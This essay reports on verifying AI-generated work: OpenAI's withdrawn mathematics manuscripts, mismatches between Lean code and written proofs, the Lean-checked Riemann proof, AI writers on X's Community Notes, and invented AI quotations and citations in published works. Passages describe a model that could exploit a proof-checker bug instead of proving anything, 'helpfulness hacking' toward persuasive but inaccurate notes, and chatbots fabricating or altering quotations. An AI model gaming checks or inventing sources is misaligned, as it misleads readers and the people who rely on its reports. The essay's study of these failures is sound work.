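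OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had Lean code. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI also corrected 14 other papers and said an internal audit had found the problems. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

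The three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4%) do not establish the error rate, because independent experts have yet to examine many of the papers. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects errors, some possibly serious, among the proofs that have no Lean version.

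Much of the remaining work falls to mathematicians who did not ask for it. Some of the papers are hard to read, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but reportedly did not endorse the findings.

OpenAI has also changed how it describes its responsibility. When it published ten results in August, its staff wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that "we take responsibility for their correctness", although a model had generated the arguments. But it called the October manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. The company still takes some responsibility for them, since it corrects and withdraws papers, but readers now bear more of the risk.

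Lean code attached to a paper doesn't necessarily prove the paper's main result. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, warns in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that readers need to run several tests on AI-generated code before relying on it, and that nobody had yet done so systematically for OpenAI's release. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes Buzzard's estimate that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that the Lean code proved the main theorem would still be wrong about 13% of the time, much like someone who assumes that a cited source supports a claim because the source exists.

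### When the code and the paper differ

Even when the code proves the right theorem, its argument may differ from the one in the paper. In September 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page paper, with accompanying Lean code, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The paper argues that solutions can break down after a finite time.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares a written proof with its formal version in code. In one step, the written proof bounds the derivatives of a solution using four more derivatives of the original function, while the closest theorem in the code needs five more. The code therefore proves a weaker estimate, by a different calculation, and the fact that the proof checker's kernel accepts it is no evidence for the stronger estimate in the written proof.

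The theorem may still be true. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. But the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the mismatch, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. Readers can rely on the code to know whether the theorem is true, provided the formal statement is right, but they have to check any estimate they want to reuse from the paper.

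Bastounis and his co-authors reproduce the problem using school algebra. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A student who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could conclude that the original argument was sound.

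The same paper argues that translating every mathematical text faithfully is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. That result concerns all possible texts, so software may still translate most real proofs correctly.

### Checking a proof nobody can read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with the company's AI model Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean code. A person who read one line every ten seconds, seven hours a day, would need more than 18 years to finish.

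A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The communities had checked four things:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it, and Alpöge had not written it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried it and obtained the same file.
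3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two separate tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

People had to read very little of the proof. According to Xataka, the statement fits on one line, though a reader also has to trust the definitions it uses. The first and third checks would have caught the faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture, which the kernel alone would have accepted.

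The kernel also needs checking. Buzzard mentions a recent bug in Lean's kernel that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. A language model that searches for anything the kernel will accept could exploit such a bug without finding a real proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. These versions give better evidence of independence than different brands of language model do, because the kernels apply the same exact rules and differ mainly in how people coded them.

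Two of the checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. No program can remove that assumption. Xataka reports that the Riemann proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so anyone who accepts other theorems that use those axioms doesn't need to make a new assumption.

Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic have since used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked this version with several programs. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and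 general acceptance by mathematicians.

### Whether a result is new and worth having

A valid proof may also prove something that mathematicians already knew. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the solutions were already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on these problems, had listed them as open because he personally knew of no solution. A proof checker could have confirmed all ten proofs without revealing that the problems had already been solved.

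Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, not just know that it is. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford says that extracting any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof has been very difficult. Another of OpenAI's results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, helped the number theorist Dongryul Kim by removing technical difficulties from his work. Yet nobody had verified the proof by late November, and Kim doubted that anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026).

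Rubinstein is trying to explain the Riemann proof with the help of AI, but his 265-page draft is still incomplete. Software can do some of the explaining, but somebody has to decide which of several hundred results deserve such an effort. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage.

### Why few other claims have a kernel

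Lean can check a proof because the claim and everything needed to establish it are written in one formal language. Claims about computer programs can also be written this way, and Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify software. Most factual claims cannot be written this way. In the example of the town's water, Lean could confirm that 30 micrograms of lead is twice a limit of 15, but not that the laboratory measured correctly or that one tap represents the whole town. Someone could write "this tap represents the town" as an axiom, and the kernel would accept it without evidence.

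An ordinary claim is also harder to translate into a formal statement than Goldbach's conjecture is. Mathematicians agree on what a prime number is, but people can reasonably dispute the starting date PolitiFact chose for its comparison of manufacturing jobs.

Some checks on factual claims, such as Statcheck and quotation checks, come close to what a kernel does. They apply fixed rules that settle most cases, so people can leave those cases to the software once they have tested it.

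## Community Notes on X, where software writes and people decide

Fixed rules cannot settle whether a post about a vaccine or a war is misleading, so the social network X asks its users. In its Community Notes system, volunteers propose short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X displays a note under the post only if enough raters with different points of view find it helpful. Since September 2025 software has written notes too, but only people can rate them. The system is therefore a very large test of the position that software may do the searching as long as people decide.

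### How a note gets onto a post

Under a simple majority vote, the larger political camp could publish any note it liked. Community Notes uses a scoring model instead, which Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a paper written partly by X staff, give in full. The model predicts each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

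The software estimates each rater's viewpoint from how they rated earlier notes, and in practice these viewpoints correspond closely to left and right. It attributes as much of the ratings as it can to the rater's viewpoint and the note's slant, so a note scores high only if its appeal doesn't depend on the rater's politics.

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes, with 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful. Everyone on the left and nobody on the right finds the first note helpful, while 80% of each group find the second helpful. Both notes average 0.8. Assume that the overall average is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient, and the viewpoints are −1 for left and +1 for right. The first note then has a slant of −0.5 and a score of only 0.1, because 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 on the right. The second has no slant and a score of 0.4, so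 it is much more likely to appear.

Agreement between opponents is better evidence than agreement between allies, because people who dislike a note's conclusion have a reason to look for its faults. But such agreement takes time to reach. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) cites findings that a helpful note took 26 hours to appear on average, and that over four years only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever displayed one. A note cuts later reposts by about 46%, but one that arrives after two days has very little effect.

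### Opening the system to AI writers

Software seemed likely to produce more notes, and sooner. When X announced AI writers in July 2025, it added "Humans still in charge", which Indicator called "a classic case of protesting too much". The first AI writer joined on 2 September.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok, describe the entry rules for AI writers in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new AI writer must submit 50 trial notes. At least 95% need working links, at least 98% must pass an abuse filter, and enough must resemble notes that people have found helpful, according to a prediction model. These tests roughly check whether the cited sources exist, but not whether they support the notes.

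After that, how many notes an AI writer may submit each day depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that X displays minus the number that raters reject, divided by all its notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and 20% allows 500. X gives AI writers posts that users have flagged by requesting a note or asking Grok whether the post is true.

Within months, AI accounts were writing a large share of the visible notes. Columbia Journalism Review reported an early count in which eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes visible each day. Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

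### AI and human notes on the same posts

The most careful comparison is Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). The two researchers, who had also worked with X staff on the 2025 paper, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and the researchers analysed 108,169 ratings of both sets of notes.

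On a scale of 0 to 100, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. Yet X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.07%) than of the human ones (18.02%).

Li and Bakker attribute the lower rate to timing. Their program could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both types of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and the scoring model pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. To correct for this, the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18), though the difference in how many would have appeared could be due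 to chance.

AI notes have only a small advantage when the same person rates an AI note and a human note on the same post. These raters scored the two notes equally 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time. X labels AI notes on the rating form, so some raters may have been reacting to the label.

Raters can also give reasons for their ratings, and they credited AI notes with good sources and neutral language more often than human ones. When they criticised a note, they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%). But they were more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed (36.6% against 25.7%), and the program did sometimes correct jokes.

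R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026, reports more favourable results. X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. The comparison favours the software, because AI writers work on posts that users have already flagged, whereas people may write about any post, including ones that few raters will see.

### The company's own writer

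The busiest AI writer is X's own Community Writer. Miller and colleagues found that from 2 to 29 June 2026 it produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X displayed, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. It therefore had nearly four times as many displayed notes per rating as all other writers combined ((52/22) ÷ (48/78) ≈ 3.8). One reason is that it withdraws notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

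Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues conclude that AI and human writers complement each other, and that people who saw an AI note were content with it. But some people may not have added a note because they never saw the post, or because they decided not to compete with software that usually writes one first.

The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of displayed notes in September 2026, the number from all other writers would have been about 89% of the total before AI writers arrived (1.86 × 0.48). Some of those other writers are also AI, so human-written notes would have fallen by more than a tenth. These figures suggest that software has added far more notes than it has displaced, but it has probably displaced some.

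### Whether people are still in charge

X's case, as Miller and colleagues present it, is that AI changes how notes are written but not how X chooses which to display, since every note needs approval from human raters who usually disagree with one another. Users' requests help direct the software to posts. Anyone who dislikes an AI note can vote against it, and enrolled writers can propose a better one. The scoring code, the ratings data and the Community Writer's own code are public. Li and colleagues add that trust in the system depends on who evaluates the notes rather than who drafts them.

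People have the final vote, but software makes most of the choices before that vote. The largest feed of flagged posts contained 682,889 posts in the June test. The Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981 of them, or 1.3%, and raters approved a note on 946 of those. People never see the drafts it discards, though they can write their own notes on posts it skips.

Raters also vote on whether a note is helpful rather than whether it is true, and they may prefer a fluent note with a misleading source to a clumsy one that is right. Li and colleagues warned in 2025 of "helpfulness hacking", in which software rewarded for helpfulness could learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. The Community Writer is exposed to this risk because one of its writing models was trained on what people had found helpful, and other models predict ratings and reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval.

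The studies of AI notes described here judge success mainly by ratings, so they can't rule out helpfulness hacking. False notes should usually score badly, because one side will want to expose them, and Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But that study appeared in 2024, before AI writers joined, and the accuracy of volunteers' notes doesn't carry over to software trained to please the same raters. A direct test would have professional fact-checkers judge a random sample of displayed AI notes without knowing who wrote them.

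The Community Writer has one safeguard that resembles a support check. For posts with images or video, a model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note says that a picture is old, the source must contain exactly the same picture. Software is still checking software, but this check compares the note with evidence instead of predicting what raters will like.

Raters are unlikely to make up for missing checks, because there are too few raters for the number of notes. A note needs about ten ratings to appear. In the R Street Institute's data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human ones still had no verdict, some because they had too few ratings and others because their support came from one political side. The institute assumed in its cost estimates that a rating takes a minute and a half, which is enough time to read a note and perhaps open a link, but not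 to investigate a disputed medical claim.

Wack and colleagues found signs that raters avoid such work. They had 382 survey participants judge false claims from about 2,250 vaccine-related posts. Claims that seemed harder to check were less likely to receive a displayed note, which the researchers think is because raters skip notes that take effort to evaluate. Notes on difficult claims may also be less convincing, although the researchers tried to rule out other explanations. If raters do skip these notes, software trained on which posts get displayed notes could learn to avoid difficult claims too.

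Raters may also ask an AI system whether a note is right. Nobody knows how many do, but 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's study cited Grok as a source. The Community Writer uses versions of Grok, so a rater who asks Grok about one of its notes may get the same mistake twice. Automation bias would make the rater less likely to look further. Li and colleagues propose instead giving raters one AI's case against a note and another AI's case for it. When Si and colleagues showed people arguments for both verdicts in an experiment, the results were mixed.

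Another objection is that control has moved to whoever runs the software. Indicator argues that a project meant to give ordinary users a voice now depends on a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, replied that "people clearly value notes from AI writers". A different concern is that, judging by the June figures, X itself now writes most of the notes on its platform. Its writer follows the same quota and scoring rules as the others, but a company can have an interest in which posts get corrected, including posts about itself.

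If X displays a false note, it is unclear who is responsible. The raters use pseudonyms, and each can say that the others agreed. Contributors can later vote the note down, which removes the error without anyone explaining it. For notes by the Community Writer, the company is the obvious one to hold responsible, since it built the program and runs the accounts. The Hamburg ruling on Grok supports that view, but X could argue that its users chose to display the note.

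People can therefore veto what appears, and they withhold approval from most AI notes. But they don't control which claims the software checks, and their approval doesn't show that anybody checked the sources.

### Letting people revise the draft

In February 2026, X launched Collaborative Notes, which gave contributors more influence over the text of notes. When a contributor requests a note, AI now drafts one, and other contributors rate it and try to improve it, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). The software then determines whether a new version is "a meaningful improvement".

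*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May 2026, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. About 40% of suggestions challenged a factual claim, and 21% were about whether the post needed a note. The software adopted 38% of criticisms of sources and 31% of editing suggestions, but only 1% of suggestions based on personal values. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing that anyone could verify, so adopting every suggestion would not have made the notes more reliable.

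Final versions scored higher than first drafts. Some of that gain may be due to chance, because X is more likely to replace badly rated notes, and a note with an unusually bad first score will tend to score higher next time. But revisions that adopted a challenge to the main claim improved more than other revisions, which suggests that people were correcting real faults.

X displayed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The main obstacle again seems to be a lack of raters. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer across all their versions, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. Still, 77% of the posts with collaborative notes had no other proposed note, so many of them would otherwise have had none.

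### Meta's change and the professionals' view

In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the United States and introduce a version of Community Notes. Meta now invites users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads to write and rate notes. Platforms that make this change often say professional fact-checking is too slow, too limited in scale, politically biased and widely distrusted.

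Community Notes can't fully replace professional reporting and fact-checking, because note writers rely on them. The R Street Institute found that AI writers often cited Reuters, the BBC and fact-checkers such as Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact. If platforms stop paying fact-checkers and professionals investigate fewer claims, AI writers will have less to cite.

In *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) asked 29 professional fact-checkers what they thought of Community Notes and AI writers. They held 28 interviews between May and September 2025 and published the study in the *Misinformation Review* in July 2026. The fact-checkers' organisations belong to the International Fact-Checking Network and work in 41 countries. The researchers grouped the answers into themes, so the study shows what concerns fact-checkers have but not how common each concern is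 in the profession.

One participant called Community Notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Participants liked its reach and brevity, and some used it to spot claims that were spreading. They complained that notes arrive late, often fail to appear on divisive topics, and come from anonymous people with no common standards. Many already used AI in their own work and thought it could draft and summarise notes. But they worried that it would invent sources and miss local context, and many said AI should not publish notes without human oversight.

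Most of the interviews took place before AI writers went live, so these were largely predictions. The worry about context has held up, since raters' most common complaint about AI notes is that they aren't needed. AI notes have done better on divisive topics than participants might have expected. R Street Institute found that X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on politics, compared with 5.7% of human ones. Fact-checkers also have a stake in the answer because Meta's change threatens their income, though this doesn't make their objections wrong.

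Participants wanted both notes and professional checks. Volunteers, with AI's help, would handle simple cases such as an old photograph presented as new, while professionals would investigate claims that are complex, contested or likely to cause harm. This would direct experts to the claims that volunteer raters seem most likely to skip. Bozkurt and colleagues say that fact-checkers would need money from the platforms to do this work, but Meta has decided to stop paying fact-checkers in the United States.

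## Published errors that passed a human check

Editors and professional fact-checkers sometimes miss errors that they could have found by texting the right person. This happened in May 2026 with *The Future of Truth*, a book by the American author and filmmaker Steven Rosenbaum about how AI affects people's ideas of truth.

### Quotations nobody had said

Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude for research and editing, and disclosed this in the acknowledgements. He has said that he marked the information that came from AI in his notes and sent those claims to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher. He recounts in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026) that the book had more than 400 citations and went through five rounds of editing.

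Five days after Rosenbaum's book was published, Benjamin Mullin of *The New York Times* asked him for the source of a quotation from an unnamed researcher. The *Times* also asked several people whether they had said what the book attributed to them. The Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, a reprint of the *Times* article, reports more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the sections the *Times* reviewed. Rosenbaum later put the total at 26.

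The journalist Kara Swisher denied saying the words attributed to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations attributed to her book weren't in it and were also wrong. Meredith Broussard had said the words attributed to her, but in a radio interview, not in the book Rosenbaum cited. The philosopher Lee McIntyre recognised the first half of a quotation but not the second, although he thought it agreed with his work.

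Barrett's and Broussard's books exist, so a checker would have to look up the quotations to find the errors. McIntyre's case is harder to catch because a fact-checker who asked only whether he held the view would probably have approved the sentence, including the quotation marks.

Rosenbaum says that broken links, false identifiers and quotations without a source were easy to spot, and that the errors that survived read well. He also says that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, a fact-checker may have approved the right words before the software changed them, and any marks in his notes would not have helped. A quotation check is reliable only if someone does it on the final text.

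Kyle Orland pointed out in Ars Technica that fact-checkers are used to assuming that a writer copied quotations word for word from a source. That assumption sensibly saved time when an invented quotation usually meant the writer had lied. Now an honest writer can unknowingly get an invented quotation from a chatbot. Checkers who follow Borel's magazine model rely on the assumption less because they work from the source material.

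*Wired* published an excerpt two days after the book came out, and its editors later added a note saying they had verified every quotation in the excerpt during fact-checking. Checking quotations was the step that failed in the book. *Wired*'s checkers were not necessarily better than the publisher's, because an excerpt is much shorter than a book and this one may have contained no false quotations.

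According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, Ars Technica retracted a story containing quotations that an AI tool had invented. Futurism's *Man Humiliated by His AI Use Says He Just Can't Quit* reports that the *Times* has also printed AI-generated wording as a direct quotation.

Rosenbaum at first took "full responsibility" for the errors. He later blamed the chatbots more, telling *The Atlantic*, in cruder words, that they had ruined the book. In October he wrote that he should have caught the errors, but also asked whether hallucinations were part of AI companies' business model. The chatbots may well have caused the errors, but Rosenbaum, unlike them, can answer to Swisher and Barrett. To some extent he has, by explaining what he thought had happened and confirming Swisher's words with her for the new edition.

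Rosenbaum also suffered much of the harm, since organisers cancelled events and a podcast dropped an interview it had recorded. The people he misquoted had to deny statements they had never made. Plagiarism Today's *AI and the Future of Lies* (2026) argues that if one of them sued, he and his publisher would be liable, not OpenAI or Anthropic.

### A reading list and four consulting firms

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer reading list that included books invented by AI. The newspaper was responsible for checking the list, but readers discovered the error, according to The Daily Beast's *Author Busted Using Fake AI-Generated Quotes in Book Critiquing AI*. The mistake wasted the time of people who went looking for the books. Anyone could have caught it with a simple check, by looking up each title in a library catalogue.

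Consulting firms have also issued reports containing errors that clients and the public expect them to catch. According to AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, Deloitte acknowledged errors in a 2025 report for the Australian government and in a Deloitte Canada report a month later, and submitted amended versions of both. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents.

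In May 2026 another large firm, EY Canada, recalled a report in which, according to one investigation, up to 60% of the references were hallucinated. The report also contained a contradiction that a reviewer could have caught without opening any sources. Its summary valued the world's loyalty points at more than $200 billion, with 30 to 50% of them unused, but later pages valued the unused points alone at more than $200 billion.

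In a case from June 2026, software found errors that people had missed. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, examined a KPMG report on how businesses use AI agents. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the report's 45 citations point accurately to real sources. Another 28 have a wrong title or other false details but probably refer to a real source, and 12 are too vague to match to one.

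GPTZero's staff also judged whether the sources they could identify supported the report's claims. Combining their two sets of verdicts gives this result:

| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| False details, but a likely source (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

An editor who deleted every citation with false details would have kept five citations, only one of which fully supported its claim, and removed eleven whose likely sources fully supported theirs. One citation for a railway's use of AI agents led to a 2019 press release that did not mention AI. Another source used "agents" to mean human employees.

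GPTZero profits when people worry about false citations, so its count needs outside confirmation. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* reports that the *Financial Times* verified the errors. UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG's report said about them. GPTZero had judged the citations for all four unsupported, including the UBS citation, which was one of the five accurate ones. The outside reporting confirms the most serious errors but not every verdict in the table.

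KPMG withdrew the report after the organisations objected, according to EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms*. By then the report had been public for about eight months. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns that people and AI systems reuse such reports because they trust the firms' names, so withdrawing a report may not stop its claims from spreading.

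A month later GPTZero reported false footnotes and invented citations in four reports by PwC Middle East. OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) covers the case, but its summary is AI-generated and relies on GPTZero's findings, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

### Invented references at AI conferences

Peer reviewers have also missed references to papers that do not exist. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, and its staff checked the citations the software flagged. They reported 100 invented citations in 53 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned. Three to five reviewers had read each paper.

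Fang and colleagues found little guidance on checking citations, so the reviewers may not have thought that looking up references was part of their job.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses these 100 citations but takes them from GPTZero's list, so it cannot confirm the count. One case is better confirmed, because Cho Kyung-hyun, a professor at New York University, publicly apologised for it. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*, he had co-authored a paper accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 that contained invented references.

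Academics have found the same problem at other conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all papers published in 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three large conferences on language technology, including their workshops. Nearly 300 papers had at least one reference to a work that does not exist, and half of those papers came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of these conferences. This makes GPTZero's count of 53 papers at NeurIPS more believable, though it doesn't verify it.

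A team at Columbia University ran an automated tool on 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) reports that the tool flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers. The share of papers affected rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026.

The rate in computer science was 11.1 per 10,000 papers, about a tenth of GPTZero's rate for NeurIPS. One likely reason is that the Columbia tool checked only references with a digital object identifier (DOI), a code that publishers assign to articles, so it would miss invented references without one. The Columbia figure also covers more than three years, and invented references were rarer in the first year.

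Two experts reviewed 400 of the flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated. The other 57 or so were false alarms. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) notes that the audit does not show that AI produced all the false references, since authors also make mistakes.

The penalties vary greatly. When the Columbia team did its audit, journals had retracted only two of the 619 papers. But a researcher in South Korea lost a paper on China's space industry and received a three-year publication ban after reviewers found errors in 17 of about 40 references, which included a Chinese policy document on eye health.

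### How long checking takes

Plagiarism Today suspects that nobody checked all the AI material in Rosenbaum's book because checking it would have taken about as long as researching it from scratch, leaving little reason to use AI. This time estimate is an opinion, and it is probably too pessimistic for quotations. A researcher has to find and read many sources to choose one, while a fact-checker only has to open the chosen source and look for the words.

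Experiments give a rough lower limit on checking time. Participants in a study by Si and colleagues needed two and a half minutes to check each claim using Wikipedia paragraphs. At that rate, one person could check 400 citations in 17 hours. But the participants didn't have to find the evidence, and they still made many mistakes.

If a professional needed an hour to check each citation, 400 citations would take 57 seven-hour working days. That is expensive for a publisher, though the book spent 15 months in editing. Checking only the direct quotations would have taken less time and could have caught all the errors that the *Times* described.

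The time a check takes also depends on how well the writer has recorded the sources. GPTZero found that matching KPMG's citations to real pages could take extensive searching, because the titles were wrong and there were no web addresses, and 12 of the 45 still remained unmatched. A false quotation can take longer to check than a true one, since the fact-checker must search the whole book and perhaps write to its author before concluding that the words aren't there.

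Every later check is easier if a writer saves the link and the exact passage when first using a source. Rosenbaum now suggests making it compulsory to trace quotations to their sources, and using AI tools to compare citations with the originals. Writers who don't keep these records save time but leave more work for whoever checks the claim later. In KPMG's case, the people left with that work included GPTZero, the *Financial Times* and the organisations that the report had misdescribed.

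### Why the cases give no error rate

Newspapers report false quotations that reach print, but not those that fact-checkers remove beforehand. Rosenbaum's 26 bad quotations are therefore weak evidence of how good his checkers were. The checkers missed 8% of the bad quotations if they caught 300 others (26 of 326), but 72% if they caught only ten (26 of 36).

Known cases also overrepresent certain kinds of error. A mistake in a book about truth makes a better story than one in a gardening manual, and a false quotation is easier to expose if the journalist it is attributed to is alive to deny it. Errors by famous firms attract investigators. Unsupported claims in reports that few people read may never be discovered.

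Audits such as Columbia's measure the rate of errors in published papers, not the share of errors that reviewers miss. Another study by the same team comes closest to measuring human checking. It found that fabricated references were about twice as common in medical preprints, which authors post before peer review, as in peer-reviewed articles (37.2 against 16.4 per 10,000). If both groups had started with the same rate, review and editing would have reduced that rate by about 56%.

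The preprints and journal papers may have differed from the start, since careless authors may be less likely to get a preprint into a journal. Journals may also run software on reference lists, in which case people deserve only part of the credit. A fairer test would compare the submitted and published versions of the same papers and record whether a person or a program found each false reference.
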